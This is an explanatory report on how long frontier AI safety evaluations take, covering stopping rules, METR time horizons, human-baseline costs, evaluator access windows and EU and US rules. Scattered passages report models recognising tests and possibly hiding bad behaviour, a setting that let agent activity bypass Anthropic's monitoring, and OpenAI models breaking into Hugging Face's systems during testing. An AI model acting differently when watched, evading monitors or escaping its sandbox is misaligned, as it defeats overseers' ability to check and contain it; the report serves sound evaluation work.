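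### When can evaluators stop?

Testers can stop early if a model crosses the threshold at which the company promised stronger safeguards, because the company already knows it should add them. If the model stays below the threshold, it is harder to know when to stop, because one more change, such as a better prompt, might raise the score.

Evaluators could stop when the gains become small, but they should at least have tried several different kinds of change first, such as new tools as well as new prompts. Suppose a model passes 30% of tasks at first, then 38%, 42% and 44% after successive rounds of new prompts. The gains have halved each time, and if that continues the score will level off at 46%. The team may only have run out of ideas for prompts, though, and new tools might still raise the score. In a small pilot, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 gave some kinds of harmful help when it could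 operate a graphical desktop that were absent or much rarer in text conversations.

Evaluators can also use the failures they have already read to set an upper limit on the model's score. Suppose the model passes 30 of 100 tasks, and they judge that 25 of the 70 failures are spurious. Fixing those 25 could raise the score to at most 55%. If the company's threshold is 60%, the evaluators can stop without repairing anything, provided they have judged the other 45 failures correctly. If they had found 45 spurious failures, the limit would be 75%, and they would have to continue. METR warns in its guidance on testing AI autonomy that this kind of correction can overestimate a model's abilities if evaluators wrongly classify real failures as spurious. For o1-preview, so many failures looked fixable that the upper limit would probably have been too high to be useful.

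A company can also replace some rounds with a safety margin, an allowance for ability that the evaluators have not found. If *S* is the measured score, *m* the margin and *T* the threshold, the evaluators can stop when

S + m < T

With a score of 44% and a threshold of 60%, evaluators could stop if the margin they allow for later gains were less than 16 points. Choosing that margin is difficult. One way is to check how far earlier models' best scores eventually rose above the evaluators' results at release. Suppose three earlier models gained 6, 9 and 14 points. A margin of 14 would have been enough for all of them. But if the new model is of the same kind, there is a one-in-four chance that its gain will exceed all three. Reducing that chance to 5% would take records from 19 earlier models. The records would be less useful for a new type of model, such as o1-preview in 2024.

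A margin saves calendar time because the company can work it out before the new model is ready. However, some models will cross the threshold only because of the margin, and the company will have to add safeguards that those models may not need. This may be worthwhile for a company in a hurry, since it can skip the remaining rounds if it applies the protections it would have used after a worse result.

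Adding a margin to a model's score does not give a credible upper limit if the test is too easy. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so adding a few hours to a score of 71 hours would not help. A margin also does little for tests of deception or sabotage. If a model behaves well in every scenario but recognises most of them as tests, evaluators have no sound measurement to add the margin to.

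More rounds of testing may not settle that case either. METR was partly reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to hide it. METR says that ordinary pre-release testing cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

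## How long do tests of AI agents on long tasks take?

A test made up of tasks that take people a week can finish in much less than a week, because agents usually work several times faster. Evaluators may need longer to time people on the same tasks, and some tasks involve waiting that no agent can skip.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

An agent with a four-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people four hours. The agent itself may take more or less time. To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person.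 If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, it counts as four hours long.

After running the agent on all the tasks, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% time horizon.

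Errors in the human completion times change the estimated time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's contractors are new to each project, and someone who knew the project well would finish sooner, so the published horizons may be too long when measured against such a person. If all the human times were off by the typical difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which is how long the horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

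### The newest estimates

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 fails half the time on tasks that take humans 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. For the next version, Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the tasks had become too easy. To find the point where a model fails half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the set's 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the set as nearly saturated, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

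METR added much longer tasks in its November update. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the work-week figure is less certain than the older ones. If the trend continues, the longest tasks models can complete will grow from one work week to four in a little over seven months, and METR will need harder tasks again.

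### What human baselines cost

A human baseline is a record of how long people spend on a task and how often they succeed. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cost is a likely reason. The table shows the cost of timing people on 20 tasks if an evaluator wants three successful completions of each task, half of all attempts fail after using the full time, and contractors earn $100 an hour.

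| Length of each task | Paid hours per task | Cost of 20 tasks | Shortest calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 48 | $96,000 | 1 working day |
| 40 hours | 240 | $480,000 | 1 working week |
| 160 hours | 960 | $1.92 million | 4 working weeks |

The shortest times assume that 120 contractors all start on the same day. Twelve contractors would need ten weeks for the week-long tasks and 40 weeks for the month-long ones. If the current trend continues, time horizons would grow about sixfold in 40 weeks.

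Three completions also give only a rough estimate of how long a task takes. If one person's time typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.3, the average of three is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. Nine completions would reduce this to about 1.3 but triple the cost. For some tasks, METR instead asks experts to estimate the time, which is much cheaper, but nobody then knows how large the error is.

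Evaluators can collect human baselines before a new model arrives, since people do the tasks without it. Some safety decisions don't need baselines. To find out whether an agent can carry out a particular cyberattack, for example, a company can have the agent attempt it in a simulated network. Human completion times matter more for comparing models over several years, or for judging how much skilled labour an agent could replace.

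### Three clocks

How long a test takes depends on how fast people work, how fast the agent works and how fast the rest of the world responds. Extra computing power affects these three speeds differently.

| Clock | Work that runs on it | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| People's | Baselines, reading transcripts, marking open-ended work | Little, except where models can take over the reading |
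| The agent's | Writing, reasoning and using tools, one step after another | Faster chips shorten an attempt, while extra chips mainly allow more attempts at once |
| The world's | Experiments, market movements, replies from other people | Little, except where the wait is itself for a computer |

METR does not publish its agents' running times, because they vary with the company that hosts the model and the software around it. A simple formula still shows what sets the time for one attempt:

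T = n × (g + w)

Here *n* is the number of steps, *g* is the average time the model takes to generate a step, and *w* is the average time its tools take to respond. An attempt with 5,000 steps of 20 seconds each takes about 28 hours.

Suppose the model accounts for 12 of the 20 seconds and the tools for the other eight. A model that ran twice as fast would finish in about 19 hours. Even one that responded instantly would need 11 hours, because it would still have to wait for its tools.

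Six attempts that would take a week on one machine can finish in 28 hours if they run in parallel on enough machines. A single attempt can't be split up this way, because its later steps depend on what happened in the earlier ones. METR chooses tasks whose steps depend on each other like this. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

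Long attempts are also more likely to break. If the test software crashes on average once every 100 hours and each crash means starting again, a 28-hour attempt takes about 32 hours on average, and a week-long attempt takes about 18 days. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by saving the state of the test every hour. Restoring a saved state works well for files on a test machine, but it can't undo an email that the agent has already sent to a real person.

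Waiting for processes outside the model can take more time than everything else. Suppose the agent in the 28-hour example also has to wait for 12 training runs of four hours each, and needs each result to design the next run. The attempt now takes 76 hours, and doubling the model's speed would save only about eight hours. More chips could shorten the training runs, but sometimes the limit on computing is part of the task. For example, METR tests models on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and giving the agent a much larger budget would change the task.

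Evaluators can sometimes shorten a test by simulating the parts that involve waiting. If an agent has to negotiate with a supplier who takes a day to answer each email, ten replies take two working weeks. A simulated supplier could answer in seconds. That may be good enough to test whether the agent bargains sensibly, but it won't show how real suppliers react to the agent. Replaying old share prices would let an agent get through a month of trading in an afternoon, but the model might have memorized those prices in training, and old prices don't move in response to the agent's trades.

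### What longer tasks reveal

Whether one long attempt reveals more than many short ones depends on why agents fail. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 steps on average, and the mistake is equally likely at any step. One attempt of 5,000 steps has a 63% chance of revealing it. Twenty-five attempts of 200 steps each have the same combined chance, and they could all run at once and finish in little more than an hour.

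Long attempts are necessary when the danger builds up during the task. An agent might lose track of an early instruction, base days of work on its own mistake, or gradually gain access to more systems. Short tests that each start from scratch would miss all of these problems.

Published results show weaknesses on open-ended work that ordinary benchmarks don't reveal. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on a separate research task it made poor choices about which success metrics to use and which information to prioritise. METR's November update included more work of this kind, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly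 below it.

Results on real office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

The tasks were also vaguer and harder to mark than a typical coding problem, so their length may not have caused the failures. Evaluators could test the effect of length by giving agents a one-day and a one-week version of the same project, with equally clear instructions.

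Open-ended tasks also take up people's time after the agent has finished, because someone has to mark the results. Agents might write 60 research reports in one day, but if two experts each spend three hours on every report, the marking takes 360 hours of work, or a week for nine people.

### Can shorter tests replace long ones?

One alternative is to divide a long project into pieces and test the agent on each. If an agent passes each of 25 pieces 95% of the time and the results are independent, it has a 28% chance of passing all 25. Its real chance of finishing the project could be higher, because an agent working on the whole project may notice an early mistake and go back to fix it. It could also be lower, because small flaws in work that passed each test may add up. The evaluator also does a difficult part of the job for the agent by deciding what the steps are. Poor results on most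 of the pieces are therefore stronger evidence that an agent can't do the whole project than good results are evidence that it can.

Evaluators could also start an agent partway through a task. If they saved the files and history of an earlier attempt at step 4,000 of 5,000, a new attempt from there would take under six hours instead of 28. They could start other copies from earlier points at the same time. This would be a quick way to look for behaviour that appears late in a project. But the new model would inherit plans and mistakes from a person or an older model, and it might behave differently with its own. It might also notice that it did not write the earlier messages and suspect a test. Evaluators could check the method by comparing its results with those of a few full-length attempts, which would still take 28 hours.

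Evaluators can avoid long runs by extrapolating, which means fitting a curve to results from shorter tasks or earlier models and extending it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test one assumption behind METR's curve, that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. An evaluator who extended the trend from the easy stretch would have predicted progress on longer tasks too early.

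Forecasts based on past trends can also be too low if progress suddenly accelerates. In November, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Extrapolation is useful for deciding which tests to prepare, but a safety assessment also has to detect a model that departs from the trend.

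### Evidence from inside the companies

Developers often use a model for their own work before the public gets it, and that work includes long projects with real colleagues and real delays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect research at the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives some of the results, which are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

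| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users. An average over all tasks would hide this difference, which could matter a great deal to a company worried about one kind of work.

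The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that internal figures like these discredit the extrapolations. According to Naam, 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. The internal horizons look so short partly because he uses an 80% success rate. Fitting the curve from METR's method to OpenAI's two October figures gives an 80% time horizon of only about 16 minutes, but a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours. Two figures are very little data for fitting a curve, but the result suggests that agents often fail even short assignments and sometimes finish long ones. A short 80% horizon should therefore not reassure a company much if it is worried about an agent that succeeds at a dangerous project one time in three.

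Internal success rates also depend on which jobs employees give the agents. Employees who learn what a model does well may stop giving it other jobs, which would raise the success rate even if the model hadn't changed. Or they may start giving it harder jobs, which would lower the rate. Internal use also can't serve as a safety check before internal deployment, because the model is already working inside the company by then.

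Outsiders need the company's cooperation to use this evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) combined a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun with questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher. METR judged the model to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably unable to fully automate AI research and development.

METR got much deeper access to study how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, including data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. Even with this access, much of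 the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra wrote that her colleagues had spent the last few months on the investigation, compared with the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1 before its release.

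## How much time do evaluators get, and what do rules ask for?

Outside evaluators have usually had between three and 15 business days to test a frontier model before its release. European Union guidance lists 20 business days as suitable for most tests, and a US executive order allows the government up to 30 calendar days. Both arrangements are voluntary, so in practice the model's developer decides how long evaluators get.

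### Access periods on record

The published figures are scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for them, spot-checked the results, and quoted the passage behind each figure. Some entries may still contain errors. The table combines miclchen's list with the periods known for releases since June 2026. Business-day counts include the first and last day and do not exclude public holidays.

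| Model | Evaluator | First access to release | Time spent testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days (5 business days) | miclchen, from METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | No figure | Up to 7 days (5 business days) | miclchen, from the system card |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | No figure | 15 days or three weeks (11 to 15 business days) | miclchen, from the system card and METR's report |
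| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks (15 business days) | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Under a week (up to 5 business days) | miclchen, from the system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | No figure | Two weeks (10 business days) | miclchen, from METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days (6 business days) | miclchen, from the system card |
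| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | No figure | 3 working days | miclchen, from the system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | No figure | 8 days (6 business days) | miclchen, from the system card |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | No figure | More than a month (over 20 business days) | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | METR | No figure | Up to 10 business days | METR |
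| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | 18 days (15 business days) | SecureBio |

Only the red-teaming of GPT-5.6 clearly lasted longer than 20 business days. GPT-5 is a borderline case because METR first had access 20 business days before the release, but had preliminary results after 17 and described the evaluation itself as taking three weeks.

The gap between access time and working time can be even larger. The American government centre CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming, so red-teaming may have taken up less than half of that week.

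Testing time also depends on which version of the model is counted. SecureBio had 15 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra, but only six of those were with the updated launch candidates, so six days is the figure to use for how long it tested the model that the public got.

UK AISI could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the last round of fixes worked.

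Many evaluations have no published duration. METR listed the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol it could use and the documents OpenAI supplied, but not the dates of its access. The table is also a poor measure of effort, because evaluators rarely publish how many people worked on a test, and ten specialists can do more in three days than one can in two weeks.

### Are evaluators getting less time?

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table partly supports this. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with the next version. But METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three during 2025, and SecureBio had much longer with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-5.5.

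A dozen figures from different evaluators can't establish a trend, and as miclchen points out, the models with published durations may not be typical. The testers who spoke to Axios would know about evaluations with unpublished dates, so their account deserves some weight even though outsiders can't check it.

Companies are certainly releasing models quickly. Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Seven weeks contain 35 business days, and four reviews of 20 business days each would take 80 if one team did them in turn. The reviews would have to overlap. The average number in progress at once is the rate of releases multiplied by the length of a review:

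(4 / 35) × 20 ≈ 2.3

An evaluator would therefore need enough staff to test two or three Google models at a time. If three companies released models this quickly, it would need enough to test about seven. With reviews of three working days, a single team could cover all three companies if the releases were spread out. With longer windows, evaluators would have to hire more people or test only some of the models.

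Longer reviews could delay models without reducing the number released. If every Google model waited four weeks, the company could still release four in seven weeks. The delay matters more when only one company accepts it, because its competitors can use those weeks to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the developer site Tenten, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. With releases this close together, a company could reasonably worry about losing four weeks.

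### The European Union's 20 business days

The best-known figure for how long an evaluation should take is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security.

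The Code's commitment is to give testing teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As miclchen quotes it, the Code states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods, but this is an example, not a fixed minimum. Charnock and colleagues at one point say companies must provide the 20 days, which is stricter than the Code's wording.

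A company could therefore defend a shorter period for a familiar automated benchmark. By the same reasoning, 20 business days would be too short for an uplift trial like Active Site's, in which participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory.

The period also includes preparation, and the Code does not specify the day it starts. An evaluator might spend eight business days adapting its tests and then 12 running them on the new model. A company could argue that this meets the 20-day requirement, even if the evaluator had expected 20 days with the model itself.

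The commitment on time covers the company's own testing teams as well as outside evaluators. A company that gives outsiders three days might still have spent 20 or more on its own tests. Short outside access therefore doesn't prove that a company has broken the Code, though it makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's results.

Companies that sign the Code also agree to have qualified outsiders test their models, with two exceptions. One applies when the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published, and the company must know enough about how it works. The new model must not create materially different dangers, score more than negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, or have any known differences that would materially increase the risk.

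A new flagship will rarely qualify for this exception, since companies build flagships to score higher than earlier models. A smaller or cheaper version of a model the company has already assessed might qualify. A company that released four models in seven weeks could perhaps use the exception for some of them, and so need fewer evaluators.

The other exception is for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. They must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. Those 20 days are for the search, not for testing. A company using this exception still has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

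Outside evaluators have often had much less time than in the Code's example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out after the Code was published, and UK AISI had at most six business days to test each one. Anthropic described the access to Sonnet 4.5 as being at "fairly short notice".

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025 to set minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete all the stages of assessing a substantially novel system. This leaves room for shorter reviews of minor updates, though it may be hard to judge whether a new version is substantially novel before anyone has tested it.

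AEF-1 is a standard that binds the evaluators who adopt it. They cannot force a company to give them more time, but they can tell readers when they had too little. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, follows it in every assessment. It publishes the period when it had access and the versions it tested, and if its access was insufficient, it explains how that probably affected its judgement of the risk.

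This disclosure is useful because a finding of low risk means less after six business days than after 20. It also puts some pressure on companies, which may not want a public report to include a complaint about access. But an evaluator who complains too often might not get invited back.

### The American 30 days

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

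The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early partly so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

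Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the full period would roughly match the European figure. But 30 days is the maximum, so a company could give the government only three. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also covers only models with advanced cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

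There was lobbying over the length of the window. According to the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft would have made the scheme compulsory.

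The three proposals come to about 64, 21 and 10 business days. The order contains no explanation of why the limit is 30 days, and the figure looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take. The 14-day proposal would have given the government about as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

The White House confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The benchmarks and the threshold for a covered model are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework itself is unclassified, but that the White House had still not released it by 10 September. The White House official who confirmed that the tests were final did not immediately explain what they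 would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

Officials met with more than ten companies on 4 August. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that government advisers told the companies they would not test open-weight models for now. This is a significant gap, because anyone can download such a model's weights and nobody can recall them afterwards.

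The same article quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, who doubts that companies could refuse to cooperate if the White House saw a threat to national security. There is some evidence for her view. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve who got access. The government may therefore be able to get more time than the order provides, but companies can't plan around rules that officials make up case by case. Five Democratic senators complained about this before the meeting and asked the White House for its criteria.

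Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are complying with its AI safety law, SB 315. These developers must also publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. But the yearly audit does not guarantee evaluators any time with a new model before its release.

### Why developers keep the windows short

Companies have practical reasons for limiting access. It burdens staff and risks leaks, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer evaluation can delay a release. Developers also often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts 20 business days ahead may test something quite different from the final product.

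The last reason is a better argument for giving evaluators updated versions of the model than for starting late. SecureBio's early access to GPT-6.2 Astra exposed a weakness and led to a repair that SecureBio could then check. If SecureBio had waited for the launch candidate, OpenAI would have learned of the weakness with at most 11 days left, instead of 18.

Companies can reduce the burden on staff by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and by using standard contracts. They can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting what evaluators can copy and recording what evaluators access. These measures take work to set up, but a company can reuse them for its next model. Competition is a harder problem because no company can make its rivals wait. A rule that applied to all of them would help, which is an argument for making the windows compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,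 has proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

The companies' own policies give them wide discretion over outside testing. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and Anthropic uses them "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says outside assessment can confirm a company's findings and add expertise where appropriate. If outside testing is only a supplement, a company has less reason to delay a release for it.

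Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows because they depend on voluntary access. Under the terms of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on its confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

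Evaluators given one to three weeks can usually run existing benchmarks and try basic attacks. Evaluators often lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo, for example, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

A company that can't give evaluators more time can sometimes give them better access. If evaluators can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, they need fewer runs to get a precise result. Detailed information about the company's own tests also helps, but only if evaluators have time to read it.

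### Access that doesn't end at release

Another approach is to give evaluators access that does not depend on a release date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, with access similar to employees', and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It recommends periodic reviews only as a temporary substitute where continuous access is not yet possible.

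Early trials of this approach were short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found that changing a single software setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely. Someone who could only query the model from outside would probably have missed this flaw.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More days would have let them read more of the material themselves, but would not have let them query the model.

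METR has also begun to assess companies over longer periods. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one exercise from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. These assessments can cover models that a company uses only internally, which a review tied to public release would miss. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful goals could do damage during training or internal tests.

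Continuous access would save evaluators from learning a company's systems again for each model. They would still need time with every new model, since its abilities and behaviour might differ from the last one's. A company could also give evaluators a permanent desk in its office but let them see the final version only three days before launch.

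## How much of the slow work can be done before the model is ready?

Evaluators who get the final version of a model only days before launch can use those days much better if everything else is ready. Active Site's team worked for more than a year on a trial that took participants eight weeks, and much of the rest of the work did not depend on any particular model.

| Preparation | What evaluators can finish early | What has to wait for the model |
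|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Working out who might cause harm, how, and where AI would help | Revising them if the model has an unexpected ability |
| Task sets | Writing, piloting and fixing the tasks | Checking that the tasks are hard enough and run properly |
| Human baselines | Recording how well and how fast people do the tasks | Nothing, unless the tasks change |
| Graders | Writing the marking scheme and practising on older models' work | Marking the new work |
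| Ethics approval | Getting a general plan approved | Review of any risk the plan did not cover |
| Panels of participants and experts | Finding, checking, training and contracting people | The sessions with the model |
| Contracts and secure access | Agreeing terms, clearing staff and testing the connection with an older model | Connecting the new model and fixing new faults |

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route, and which steps AI would make easier. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods from other industries that could help specialists write one. In some, a group works through "what if" questions, and in others it starts from an accident and works back to the possible causes. Ziosi and colleagues also find that AI companies' safety policies focus on what a model can do and less systematically cover how and where people will use it. A company often knows the planned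 uses before the model is ready, so it could fill this gap early.

Human baselines are the easiest slow work to do before the model is ready. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has given 57 specialists a test in which they study a small set of experimental results and then design RNA sequences. When Anthropic gave the test to Claude Mythos Preview, the model made eight attempts, each with a two-hour limit on tool use, and Anthropic could compare the results with the existing human scores. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model could not have memorised them.

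The control group in an uplift trial also works without the new model, so researchers could run it months earlier. But the two groups would then differ in more than access to the model, because people who volunteer in March may not resemble those who volunteer in September. Researchers could recruit everyone at once, assign them to groups at random and run the control group first, but the information available online would still change before the second group started. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, a fixed baseline that gets harder to recreate every year.

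The same marking scheme can be used for several models. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhDs write plans for rebuilding a difficult virus, and the consulting firm Deloitte designed the scheme for marking them. The scheme lists 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic has used this trial to compare four models.

Experts who return for each new model can compare it with the last one. Anthropic reports that biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower. But such ratings are rough. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero out of four.

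Companies can get trial participants and testers from other organisations. Anthropic found participants for an earlier trial through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, names an outside body for each kind of test: a security company for hacking, a defence ministry research centre for overall risk, and the government's Spiez Laboratory for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Once a company has named such partners, they can clear staff and reserve time before a candidate model exists.

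The test environment also has to be secure before the model arrives. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier testing and tighter sandboxes help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container. A sandbox that held last year's model therefore has to be checked again before it is used for a new one.

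### Rehearsing on older models

In a rehearsal, evaluators run the whole assessment on a model that is already public. They learn how long each step takes, which tasks are broken and whether the graders agree, while a delay does little harm. They also get the older model's scores, which they will need for comparison.

The comparison is only fair if the conditions stay the same. In the virology trial, participants given two days with Claude Opus 4 made an average of 8.4 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those given three days with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those given four days with Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the time allowed may explain some of the difference. It later reported that the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 groups both had 16 working hours, spread over different numbers of days.

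A company can also set its thresholds in advance, though it may not keep them. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical errors would be an important sign of growing ability. In February 2026 it lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better matched the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out such a plan. Opus 4.6 was well above both thresholds, so the change made no difference to its result. Two months later, participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but above the new one.

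Rehearsals can't reveal every technical fault. Newer models come with new settings, such as how much effort to spend on a question, and Anthropic had to update its software for the Virology Capabilities Test to support them. It then had to check that the new scores were comparable with the old ones.

### Testing checkpoints during training

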